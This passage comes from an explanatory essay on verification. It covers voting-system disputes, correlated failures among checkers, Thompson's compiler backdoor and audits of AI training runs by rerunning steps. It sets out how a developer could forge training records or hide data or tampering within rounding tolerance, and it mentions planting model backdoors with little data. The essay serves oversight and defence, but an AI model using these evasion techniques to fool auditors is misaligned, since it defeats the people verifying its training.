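If the attacker's penalty for getting caught is ten times the value of a stolen vote, c is 10. The voter should cast her first ballot 11 times out of 12, and the attacker gains on average only one-twelfth of a vote from her. If there is no penalty, c is 0. Her best strategy is to toss a coin, and the attacker steals her vote half the time. Even a voter who chooses perfectly at random is therefore poorly protected if nothing happens to a device she catches cheating.

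### What can a complaint prove?

If Alice presses "Adams" but her device encrypts a vote for Brown, it can answer her challenge with "Brown, r = 3". She then has no proof of cheating, because her memory is the only evidence that she pressed "Adams". Appel and colleagues find this weakness in STAR-Vote, a proposed polling-station system that uses the Benaloh challenge. A voter can prove that the machine encrypted the printed vote wrongly, but she can't prove that it printed the wrong vote. An attacker who understands this will make the machine print the wrong vote.

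They conclude that software independence is too weak a requirement, because it doesn't specify who must be able to detect a fault. They would require two more properties. A voting system is *contestable* if, whenever faulty software changes the outcome, the system can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is *defensible* if officials can produce convincing public evidence that a correct outcome is correct, even when something has gone wrong. Without defensibility, people can discredit an honest election by falsely claiming that the machines changed the outcome.

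Could officials act on the number of complaints, even if no single one proves anything? Bernhard and colleagues calculated how many to expect when the winning margin is 1 percent and each polling station has 1,000 voters. The attacker has to switch five votes per station and have them stay switched. If voters correct a share d of the altered ballots, the attacker must alter 5/(1 − d) of them, and the station hears

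5d / (1 − d)

complaints. That is 20 if voters correct 80 percent of altered ballots, and 1.25 if they correct 20 percent. At the 6.6 percent in the library experiment, it is about 0.35, or one complaint for every three polling stations.

A larger fraud would produce more complaints, but still not many. Appel and colleagues imagine machines that switch 5 percent of votes. If one voter in ten checks carefully, and half of the careful checkers whose votes were switched notice the change, one voter in 400 will ask for a new ballot. The fraud still shifts the margin by 9.5 percentage points (the paper gives 9.75). A rule that cancels the election when one voter in 400 complains would let a few liars cancel any election. An investigation might find malware, but finding none wouldn't prove that the machines had been clean.

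Officials could instead watch for an unusual number of requests for new ballots. Appel and colleagues suppose that 1 percent of voters normally ask for one and that cheating raises this to 1.3 percent. To tell these rates apart with a 1 percent chance of error in each direction, officials would need 28,300 votes, even if they knew the normal rate exactly. Twenty-three of California's 58 counties have fewer than 60,000 registered voters, so at 50 percent turnout they would have too few votes for this test.

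Public tests of the kind Benaloh and Rivest's guide recommends would provide better evidence. Appel and colleagues accept that enough realistic tests might make ballot-marking devices contestable. They object that testers would have to imitate the full variety of real voters, and that if a test did expose cheating, the only remedy would be a new election. Testing faces a more basic obstacle when people vote at home, because officials can't learn what is on Alice's phone by testing their own.

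Basin and colleagues formally analyzed what it takes to resolve disputes in which a voter says she cast a certain ballot and the authority says she didn't, or the reverse. By the end of the election, either the public list must be right or an honest voter must have evidence that would convince any outsider. It must also be impossible for anyone to produce such evidence against an honest authority. They proved that meeting these requirements is possible only under strong assumptions, and identified seven minimal sets of them. In every set, the voter has some reliable way of getting her ballot to the authority, and there are also devices that people can at least partly trust, or communication that outsiders can witness. For example, observers might watch voters put their ballots into a box, or a voter might be able to try several computers, and finally a polling station, until she gets a valid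 confirmation.

No protocol in their model can guarantee timely evidence if the voter's device is wholly untrusted. The model also covers only disputes over whether the list contains the ballot the voter sent. When a computer encrypts the ballot for her, the model assumes that this computer is honest, which is what Alice disputes.

Tusk said VoteSecure has no dispute procedure because each jurisdiction has its own views and can have a vendor build what it prefers. Appel replied that jurisdictions have nothing to choose from, since no known method works. Basin and colleagues' result largely supports Appel where votes travel through untrusted phones. A jurisdiction could still let a voter who sees a failed check vote in person, but that would rescue only her own vote, not those of people who never checked.

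### Codes on paper

Switzerland's method doesn't require a second computer for checking. Before the election, each voter receives a sheet by post with a different secret code beside each choice. She votes online, and several independent servers jointly compute the code for the encrypted vote they have received. Her screen displays this "return code", and she compares it with the one printed beside her choice. The servers produce a code only if they all agree on what the vote is, so one honest server is enough to stop them from returning the code for Adams when the vote is for Brown. Malware on her phone can't fake the right code because it has no access to the sheet.

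The printed sheets do address the problem of hacked devices, but whoever prints them knows every code, so voters must now trust the printer and the post. Officials can at least inspect a printing works, which they can't do with every voter's phone. Voters must also keep the sheet away from the phone. Phones can now read text through the camera, and a voter who copies her long login key that way may show the phone the whole sheet. In an earlier post on Princeton CITP's blog, Appel argues that this has made the method behind the Swiss system obsolete.

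The codes also make checking easier, and every participant in one earlier study noticed an altered vote. But malware can leave the code out and falsely show it as already checked. Hilt and colleagues tested this attack with 150 people in Germany, who received their voting materials by post. Between 36 and 54 percent noticed the attack, depending on the version of the system, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant.

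Hilt and colleagues also tried to make sure that complaints got through. In two of the versions, the sheet had a complaint code for the voter to enter on a separate website, and a second code that the site should display in return. If the second code doesn't appear, the complaint has probably gone to the attacker, and the voter should try another device. Of the 48 people who tried to complain using these codes, 30 first did so on the compromised device. Seventeen of them realised this and tried again. In total, 35 of the 48 complaints (73 percent) got through, compared with 6 of 16 in the version without complaint codes.

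Those 35 successes came from 100 participants, a rate more than high enough to alert officials to a widespread attack. However, the complaint code proves only that officials received the complaint, not that the voter is telling the truth, and Hilt and colleagues warn that an easy complaint channel may attract false reports. Printed codes and better instructions therefore weaken the premises about devices and people much more than the ones about procedure.

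### Compared with what?

Tusk's most general reply was that voting already goes wrong. Volunteers don't turn up, somebody pulls a fire alarm, and trucks lose crates of postal ballots. He thought it made no sense to demand that mobile voting be perfect when existing methods are so far from it.

He is right that the fair comparison is with real elections, but Appel answers that losing a crate of ballots is a different kind of failure from malware. The loss affects only the ballots in that crate, and officials can usually discover it, measure it and often make up for it. Malware can change votes everywhere from one remote location, and nobody may ever know. People accept the risk of malware when they bank online, but banks can trace each payment and have procedures for disputing it, and ballot secrecy prevents officials from doing the same with votes.

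Paper ballots also let officials correct a wrong result. Appel and colleagues regard hand-marked paper ballots as the only practical technology that is both contestable and able to recover the right result. If hacked scanners miscount the votes, a recount before witnesses reveals the error and shows who won. This works only if officials store the ballots securely and audit them.

Tusk's comparison is more persuasive for people who don't have that option. Kiniry and Zimmerman note that some American military and overseas voters already return their marked ballots by email, fax or an online system. If an attacker changes one of those ballots on the way, there is no public list or proof that could reveal the change. VoteSecure's checks would make a hacked server much easier to catch, though a hacked phone could still change these voters' votes.

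## Why does adding more independent challengers not solve the problem?

The detection formula for ballots implies that enough challenges will almost certainly expose a cheating computer, but only if their results are independent. Challengers who use the same app, compiler or documents may all miss a fault for the same reason, in which case adding more of them helps very little.

### One shared weakness

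Suppose a developer has tampered with one step of a training run, and each of n challengers inspects a random 5 percent of the steps. With a sound checking program, each has a 5 percent chance, p, of finding the altered step. But they all use the same program, and there is a probability b that the developer has corrupted it so that it approves everything. They all miss the alteration if the program is corrupt, or if it is sound and nobody happens to inspect the right step:

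P(all miss) = b + (1 − b)(1 − p)ⁿ

| Challengers | b = 0 | b = 1% | b = 10% | b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 60.3% | 63.9% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 10.5% | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 90.0% |

With b at 10 percent, increasing the number of challengers from 100 to 1,000 lowers the chance of a miss only from 10.5 to 10.0 percent. Halving b with 100 challengers lowers it to 5.6 percent.

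You can't measure b by testing challengers one at a time. Suppose each of a hundred challengers catches 5 percent of faults when tested alone. If each catches an independently random 5 percent, together they miss only about 0.6 percent. But if they all catch the same faults, they miss 95 percent, the same as a single challenger.

Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have used models of this kind for decades. In the simplest, the beta-factor model, a fraction β of each component's failures affect all similar components at once. If a pump fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, two independent pumps would both fail once in a million. If β is 10 percent, both fail about once in 10,000, and a third pump makes almost no difference. To decide which components might fail together, the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, looks for similarities such as manufacturer, purpose, maintenance and environment.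 It also warns that uncertainties in the modelling can exaggerate the danger, so similarity is a reason to look for a shared weakness but doesn't prove there is one.

For a plant, b describes accidents, and engineers can estimate it from past accidents. An attacker deliberately looks for the part that the challengers share. If a hundred challengers rely on one app, corrupting the app is easier than deceiving each of them separately.

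### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

One possible remedy is to have different people write the checking programs. Engineers have long used this approach, called N-version programming, to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the output that most of them agree on. The flap controls of the Airbus A310, for example, ran two separately written programs and disconnected if their outputs differed.

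*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

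The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed on more than one input in 1,000. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written in different states still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one California program failed on all of them too, although it failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed together.

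Some of the mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same answer as comparing the angles, which is false when a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

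Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment used a small problem and was run casually, without the strict rules the method requires. They cited their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed from six programs before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had not tested whether failures coincided more often than chance would predict. They added that the UCLA study's 64-page specification had dictated algorithms, which left less room for diversity. A NASA-led study, in which one of the critics took part, had meanwhile reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

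The reply is convincing on the statistics, because a vote compares programs' outputs, not the faults inside them. The critics were right that a few hundred lines of student code are poor evidence about large systems, but Knight and Leveson had already limited their conclusion to the problem they tested. They had also said that N-version programming might still be useful, though less so than the theory predicted.

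*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Forty-eight programs, in three programming languages, passed the entry test. More than one program failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many programs made the same geometry mistake, calculating the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

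Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide, which cut average failures from 387 to 131. Voting worked best against errors that only one program made. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst trio failed on 419. But within each of the three languages, programs also failed together on 419 inputs, and voting couldn't remove an error that two members of a trio shared.

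A verifier can easily have AI write a hundred checking programs, but they may provide much less protection than a hundred independent programs would. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 224 programming problems, groups of three or five AI-written programs gained less than half as much from voting as independent programs would have. When one model wrote the whole group, they gained less than 30 percent as much. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt.

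A verifier would struggle to show by measurement that b is small. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Checking a training run requires less extreme reliability, but to be 95 percent confident that b is below 1 percent, a verifier would still have to stage about 300 realistic frauds and see its challengers catch every one. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of fraud the verifier had thought of.

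### The compiler that corrupts its own successors

The students' errors overlapped by accident, and never in all 27 programs at once. A deliberate attack can blind everybody.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which computers can run. A compiler is itself a program, so another compiler has to translate its source code. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the lecture he gave on receiving the Turing Award, described how to exploit this:

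1. Alter a compiler's source code so that, whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that opens every account.
2. Add a second alteration, which recognises the source code of the compiler itself and inserts both alterations into the translation.
3. Compile the altered source code once, and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Remove both alterations from the source code.

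Anyone who now recompiles the compiler from its clean source code gets another corrupted compiler, which adds the secret password to every new login program. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never noticed. He had also corrupted their disassembler, the tool that would have let them inspect the machine code.

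A thousand experts could read every line of the source code and find nothing wrong, because the source code has no flaw. If reading source code is the only check, b is 1. Thompson added that an attacker could do the same at a lower level, such as in a processor's microcode, where it would be almost impossible to detect. Compilers also process both the software that trains a model and the software that a verifier would use to check it.

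### Rebuilding and comparing

Reproducible builds protect against a simpler attack, in which someone publishes clean source code but distributes a program made from something else. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools and settings gets exactly the same file. Outsiders can then rebuild the program and check that its hash matches the distributed version's. Making a build reproducible takes some care, because a compiler may insert the date or process files in an order that varies. Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), observes that many organisations don't record enough information to regenerate their own programs.

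If everyone rebuilds with Thompson's compiler, however, everyone gets the same corrupted file and all the hashes match.

Wheeler's solution is diverse double-compiling, an idea that he credits to Henry Spencer. It requires a second compiler, T, with a separate origin. Call the suspect compiler A and its published source code S. In the simplest case, A's makers say that they produced it by compiling S with A itself. The test then has four steps:

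1. Compile S with A, and check that the result is identical to A. This confirms that the process is repeatable, but Thompson's compiler would pass.
2. Compile S with T. Call the result B.
3. Compile S again, this time with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

B will differ from A, because different compilers produce different machine code. But B should behave like an honest A, because both are translations of S. Wheeler compares this to a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will translate it differently, but both translations will print 4. Here the translated programs are compilers, so their output is machine code. If A is honest, A and B must produce the same file from S, so C will be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's alterations, C will differ from A, because the alterations are in neither S nor T and so won't be in C.

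If A's makers built A with another compiler, such as an older version, the tester compiles that compiler's source code with T and uses the result to compile S.

The dissertation proves formally that if C matches A, then A corresponds to S, given certain assumptions. It also proves that an honest A always matches under normal conditions, so a mismatch means A is corrupt or some other assumption is false. The assumptions are demanding. T must translate S correctly. There must be no trap that affects the test in T, in the computers that run the test, in the program that compares the files, or in the process by which the tester obtained them. The compiler must also always give the same output for the same input. Even then, a match shows only that A came from S, so someone still has to read S to see whether it is harmless.

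Knight and Leveson's experiment raises a possible objection to the method, because separately written compilers can share errors. Wheeler replies that honest programmers may make the same mistake but are extremely unlikely to write the same self-reproducing trap by accident. The compilers also have to agree on only one input, S, whereas the students' programs had to agree on a million. This is a good answer when the question is whether somebody has planted a trap in A. One challenger with an unrelated compiler can therefore expose an attack that a thousand challengers with copies of A would miss, and repeating the test with several unrelated compilers forces the attacker to corrupt them all.

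### What independence has to cover

Challengers of a training run would need checking software that comes from different makers, follows different designs and depends on different toolchains (compilers, libraries and processors). Otherwise, Thompson's attack could reach all of the challengers through the part they share.

Challengers must also have different interests. Two auditors who both hope for the developer's next contract have the same reason to overlook a problem, even if they use different software. Some checking methods need only one honest challenger, but an honest challenger will still miss a problem if compromised computers hide it from every challenger.

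Challenges must be unpredictable to the developer, just as ballot challenges must be unpredictable to the voting device. They must also be unpredictable to the other challengers. If a hundred people each choose a random 5 percent of the steps independently, they all miss a single altered step 0.6 percent of the time. If they all take their choices from the same random number generator, they inspect the same steps and miss it 95 percent of the time.

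Finally, the data must reach the challengers by different routes. Suppose they meet all the other conditions but work from one record of the run, supplied by the developer. More challengers will help if the developer falsified the record carelessly, for example by changing one step without recalculating the later ones. But if the developer left out a whole stage of training, the record can be consistent throughout. It then contains no altered step to find, and b is close to 1 for everyone who reads it.

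If b is 99 percent, a hundred or even a million challengers with that record will all miss the omission 99 percent of the time. Adding one person who reads an electricity meter that the developer doesn't control, and who has an even chance of noticing the extra computing, lowers the chance that everyone misses it to about 50 percent.

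## How can an outsider check a training run by repeating parts of it?

A verifier with access to the developer's record can repeat part of the training on other computers and check whether it produces the same weights. This is called re-execution. It resembles the check Alice makes at home with her receipt, because the device or developer commits to a result and someone else then redoes the calculation. Alice's calculation takes a moment, but repeating all of Llama 3.1's training would cost about as much as the original run, so a verifier has to choose which parts to repeat.

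### The protocol

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, designed such a check for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a language model, which means training an existing model further. Applied to a developer and a verifier, it would go like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the code, the settings, the starting weights and the dataset, including the order in which the model will read it.
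2. During training, the developer produces a hash for every step and saves a checkpoint at regular intervals. Each hash also covers the previous one, so nobody can later reorder the steps.
3. After the last step, the developer seals the record by publishing a single hash that covers all of it.
4. Random numbers that nobody could have predicted then decide which steps the verifier will check.
5. For each chosen step, the developer supplies the last checkpoint before it and the batches that followed. The verifier reruns the training from there and compares the results with the record.

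The seal must come before the random numbers, just as the voting device must print its receipt before it asks whether to cast the ballot. In ReplayAudit's full design, the numbers come from a public beacon, a service that regularly publishes new random values, but the prototype generated its own.

Each checkpoint must contain the weights, the optimizer state, the state of the random number generator, and the current position in the training data. If the developer leaves any of these out, an honest rerun can give the wrong result.

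*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes keeping the weights and data secret by doing the reruns on a small cluster of chips that has no connection to the outside world and that both sides must be able to trust. The verifier sees only hashes before the reruns, and afterwards learns only whether the checks passed.

### What the verifier compares

A model with a single weight, w, is enough to show what a rerun involves. It predicts y by multiplying w by x, and its error is (wx − y)². The slope of that error, 2(wx − y)x, is the gradient. Training moves the weight a little way in the opposite direction:

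w_new = w − η · 2(wx − y)x

Suppose that the weight w is 2, the learning rate η is 0.1, and the developer has committed to the example x = 1, y = 1. The gradient is 2, so the new weight should be 1.8. If the developer secretly used x = 1, y = 0 instead, the gradient was 4 and the recorded weight is 1.6. A verifier who reruns the step with the declared example gets 1.8 and sees that it doesn't match the record.

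Real training averages the gradient over a whole batch. Developers also commonly use an optimizer called Adam, or a variant of it, which keeps two running averages for every weight. In slightly simplified form, with g for the gradient, one step is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + δ)

The settings β₁ and β₂ are a little below 1, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The verifier starts from the recorded θᵢ, m and v, repeats these three lines for k steps, and arrives at its own version of the weights, θ′ᵢ₊ₖ. It can then demand an exact match, H(θ′ᵢ₊ₖ) = H(θᵢ₊ₖ), or accept a small difference:

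‖θᵢ₊ₖ − θ′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The bars stand for distance, the square root of the sum of all the squared differences, and ε is the tolerance.

Storing the record is expensive. The weights of Llama 3.1 take up 810 gigabytes, and the two running averages would add about 3.2 terabytes if each number takes four bytes. A thousand such checkpoints would fill about four petabytes.

### How much cheating does a sample catch?

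If the developer tampers with one step and then continues normally, every later step follows correctly from the altered weights. As Xia and colleagues point out, the record then contains only one wrong step. The verifier has to rerun that step to find the tampering. If the verifier reruns ten of 200 steps, chosen at random, there is a 5 percent chance that they include a single altered step. The chance of including at least one altered step rises to 23 percent if five were altered and 41 percent if ten were.

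Suppose a training run has a million steps with a checkpoint every thousand, and a verifier reruns 50 of the 1,000 segments. This uses 5 percent of the original computing. The verifier has a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one tampered segment if the developer tampered with 100, but only a 5 percent chance if the developer tampered with one.

Sampling is therefore a poor way to check that the model was never trained on particular material. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that a few pieces of data can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger.

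To help a verifier find suspicious steps, Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how sharply the model's error changed and how far the weights moved, then sampled more heavily from those that looked suspicious. In 200-step runs of a model with 7 billion weights, the suspicious group contained 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps in which the trainer had skipped the update. On a smaller model, the ranking shortened the audit by 49 percent for one kind of learning-rate change and 67 percent for another. It lengthened the audit by 38 percent when skipped updates fell outside the suspicious group.

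Those savings are also optimistic, because Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes knowing which steps they had altered. A real verifier doesn't know that and has to rely on the developer's figures for the ranking. A developer who knows the method will choose tampering that looks ordinary, so I expect plain random sampling to remain the safer default.

### A false record that still reproduces

A record is *faithful* if rerunning the recorded steps gives the recorded results. It is *unique* if producing a different record that also passes this check would take an impractical amount of effort. Rerunning the steps directly tests only whether the record is faithful.

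In the one-weight model, the developer secretly used x = 1, y = 0, which took the weight from 2 to 1.6. The example x = 2, y = 3 gives the same gradient, 4, when the weight is 2. If the developer declares that example instead, every rerun will give 1.6 and match the record, even though the developer trained on a different example. Finding such a substitute is much harder for a model with billions of weights, but a verifier needs to know how much harder.

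Early work assumed a less capable cheat. Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in 2021 so that a company could show it had trained a model rather than stolen it. The owner saves checkpoints during training, and the verifier reruns some of the segments between them, starting with those in which the weights changed most. As Shavit explains, the method was meant to stop a thief who has the finished model and the training data, but not the order in which the data was used. Even so, researchers later found ways to forge records that passed the check.

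Shavit wanted to use such records to enforce rules on training, which is harder because the possible forger is now the developer, who knows exactly what happened in the real run and might use twice as much computing as that run took to hide a violation. Shavit therefore defined a good protocol as one in which the verifier needs little computing to check a run and a forger would need as much as possible to fake one. No known method came with a proof that forgery would take a lot of computing.

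Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data in 2023. A model temporarily does unusually well on text it has just been trained on, so a checkpoint carries traces of the latest batches, which the method uses to check the declared data. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, accept that this defeats several known forgeries, but object that the effect may not occur in every kind of training. *Training Witnesses* adds that the method is poor at detecting undeclared data, because traces of the declared data don't show that nothing else was used.

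A verifier can make forgery harder by restricting what counts as a valid record. Shavit would require the starting weights to come from a known random number generator and a short seed. Otherwise a developer could present half-trained weights as a random starting point, or pass off one long run as several short ones. It also helps if the developer commits to the data in advance, when it can't yet know which weights a forged record would have to produce. This doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training.

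The order of the data matters too. To hide x = 1, y = 0 behind x = 2, y = 3, the developer must place the substitute at a step where w is exactly 2, because at any other weight the two examples have different gradients. If a public beacon fixes the order after the developer has committed to the dataset, the developer can't choose where the substitute goes. The verifier can confirm that the order is random by repeating the shuffle from the seed. OPEN-1B's data loader could support this check because its order depends only on the seed and the lists of files, so one computer can reconstruct what each chip in the cluster read.

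Under these restrictions, the developer can still write strange code or invent strange data. Testing for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution is still an unsolved problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

### Finding the first disagreement

If someone else can repeat the whole run, settling a dispute about it takes little further computing. Srivastava and colleagues describe a trainer, an auditor who repeats the training, and a judge who can do only a little computing. The trainer and the auditor save hashes of the weights at the same intervals and combine them in Merkle trees. If the two roots match, the auditor has nothing to dispute. If they differ, the parties look for the first saved point at which their hashes differ.

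Suppose the run has a million steps. The judge asks both parties for their hash after step 500,000. If the hashes match, the dispute lies in the second half, and if they differ, it lies in the first. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, about 20 questions are enough to find a step where they agree on the starting weights but disagree on the result. The judge repeats that step and sees who is wrong. A trainer who refuses to answer within the time limit fails the audit.

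For a frontier model, even one step may be too much for the referee to recompute. *Verde* (2025), by researchers at the company Gensyn and elsewhere, treats the step as a graph of smaller operations, such as multiplying two matrices. The parties can search this graph in the same way. If a step contains 30,000 operations, they can find the first one they disagree on with 15 more questions, and the referee has to recompute only that operation.

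A calculation can settle this dispute because both sides have committed to the same inputs. Alice can't get a similar ruling when her device claims that she pressed "Brown", because no calculation can show which button she pressed.

The method assumes that at least one party is honest and that the referee's own computer works correctly. If the trainer and the auditor collude, or the same corrupted library gives both the same wrong result, their roots match and nobody calls the referee. The honest party must also have repeated the entire computation. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that another company that trains models could do this when a client suspects foul play. Few organisations could repeat a run costing $100 million, and most of those would be the developer's competitors.

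When both parties are honest, they must also get exactly the same weights, because even the smallest rounding difference changes the hash and looks the same as fraud.

### Why honest computers disagree

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in a common 32-bit format. The total is 0.200000002980 in that order, but 0.200000017881 if the computer adds 0.2 before −0.1.

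An accelerator splits long sums among thousands of small processors and then combines their results. Different types of chip split the sums differently, and even on one chip, the order in which the results are combined can depend on which processor finishes first. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports that ordinary software for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others, repeated its gradients exactly on at most 8 percent of the input sizes tested. *EigenAI* (2026) tested a finished model and got identical results every time on two separate H100 machines, but never between an H100 and the older A100.

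Each step builds on the last, so these differences grow. One response is to accept recomputed numbers that match the originals within a tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, which does this and so runs on ordinary equipment without changes to the training software.

But a tolerance also leaves room for cheating. Each rerun starts from a recorded checkpoint, so a developer could push the weights by slightly less than ε in every segment and pass every check. Over 1,000 segments, this could add up to nearly 1,000ε. *OVIG* observes that many replay checks reduce a whole stretch of training to a single distance, so the checker can't tell scattered rounding errors from a small push in a chosen direction. According to Srivastava and colleagues, such rounding errors made proof-of-learning easy to forge.

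### The cost of exact repetition

Srivastava and colleagues removed the differences between chips by calculating with more digits than the model needs and then rounding the results. Rounding usually eliminates tiny discrepancies, but occasionally two chips' results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, one chip might get 2.4999 and the other 2.5001. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded the borderline values, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

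This gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia chip, for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. Because the parties could compare hashes, they needed far less storage than proof-of-learning, which would have needed more than 140 times as much to minimize its error and would still have had some. However, both models were thousands of times smaller than Llama 3.1.

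Exact repetition takes less extra computing time if the verifier uses the same type of chip as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown for a 7-billion-weight model on eight H100s, using software that always adds numbers in the same order. Each step took 1.6 percent longer with passages of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent longer with 4,096, and 8.2 percent longer with 8,192. Nearly all the extra time went on calculating gradients for attention.

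That overhead is already shrinking. With FoldAttention's software, the time for a training step of a 1-billion-weight model stayed within 0.5 percent of the usual time, and three runs of 2,000 steps from scratch ended with identical weights. Xia and colleagues reran 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, and every bit matched.

Frontier training adds a difficulty that was largely absent from these tests. Developers often split each layer among several chips, which must then add up their partial results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the available ways of fixing the order of addition cut communication speed by 64 to 89 percent. They think the chips could hide much of the delay by calculating while they wait, and that purpose-built software could eliminate the delay, but nobody has shown this at frontier scale.

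Repeating training steps exactly on different types of chip takes much more computing. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, so that anyone can rerun any of its 80,957 steps on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. Gensyn's library, RepOps, fixes the order of every sum and makes all the chips follow the same rounding rules.

| Work | Where results repeat exactly | Test | Extra cost |
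|---|---|---|---|
| FoldAttention | Same type of chip | 1 billion weights | Up to 0.5% more time |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Same type of chip | 7 billion weights, 8 H100s | 1.6 to 8.2% more time |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Nvidia, Apple and ordinary processors | 1.6 billion weights, 48 H100s | About 5 times slower |

The figure for OPEN-1B doesn't include hashing the weights, which Gensyn did after every step. With hashing, training was nearly seven times slower than with standard software. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the time that hashing adds by doing it on the accelerators.

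One proposal is for many independent auditors to check one step each until they have covered the whole run, which would also deal with the weakness of sampling. The auditors would have to coordinate, because if they chose steps at random, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover all 80,957. They would also all rely on RepOps, a proprietary library, unless somebody wrote an independent version that follows the same rules.

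*Training Witnesses* proposes a way to check a run with less rerunning. At every step, the method multiplies the weights by fixed sets of numbers to make a short fingerprint. A change that doesn't show up in the fingerprint has to affect many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch with an occasional rerun. On a 2-billion-weight model, this added at most 19 percent to the time and 11 percent to the memory. But the practical version relies on a deliberately obscured program on the trainer's own machine, and assumes that the trainer can't imitate or modify it.

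Reinforcement learning takes more computation to repeat, because the verifier must also reproduce the text that the model wrote during training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes early software that made a model's output exactly repeatable but reduced the model's speed by about 61.5 percent. The team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, cut the loss of speed to about 34 percent and helped extend the method to fully repeatable reinforcement learning.

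Developers would have to keep training repeatable as their software changes. In a LessWrong discussion of verifying AI computing between rival states, one commenter argued that a single unrepeatable component anywhere in the software breaks exact replay, and that any update can introduce one. The proposal's author replied that developers increasingly want repeatable software anyway, because it makes training more stable. The commenter accepted this for running models but still thought repeatable training would be much harder. The 2026 results suggest that the commenter was too pessimistic about speed, at least on one type of chip, but they don't show that a company can keep a whole fleet repeatable through years of updates.

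Even with exact repetition, a mismatched hash doesn't prove that the developer cheated. According to the same proposal, it could also come from a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit in a chip. A flipped bit can leave a single wrong step in the record, just as a single act of tampering does. Searching inside the step may help tell them apart, because a flipped bit should first appear as one wrong number in one operation, while undeclared data would change the calculation from the start. Under the proposal, both sides would test the system beforehand to learn what its false alarms look like, and agree on a series of increasingly intrusive inspections to follow any mismatch.

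## Can a cryptographic proof remove the need to trust anyone's computer?

Re-execution requires a second set of powerful computers that both sides trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer does all the heavy computation and sends over a short file that the verifier can check on an ordinary computer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a survey of the resources such proofs require, reports that checking takes milliseconds to seconds.

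Such a proof is cryptography's best answer to hacked computers. It can be trusted even if the machines that make it are full of malware, because it is practically impossible to make a passing proof of a wrong calculation. The machine that checks the proof does have to work properly, but the verifier can use an old laptop that has never been online, or ten computers from ten makers. Anyone else who has the file can do the same, so an attacker would have to compromise all of these machines. If a check fails, there is nothing to dispute, as with the public proofs in an election.

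### Checking without recomputing

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer states that A × B = C, where (with semicolons between the rows)

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

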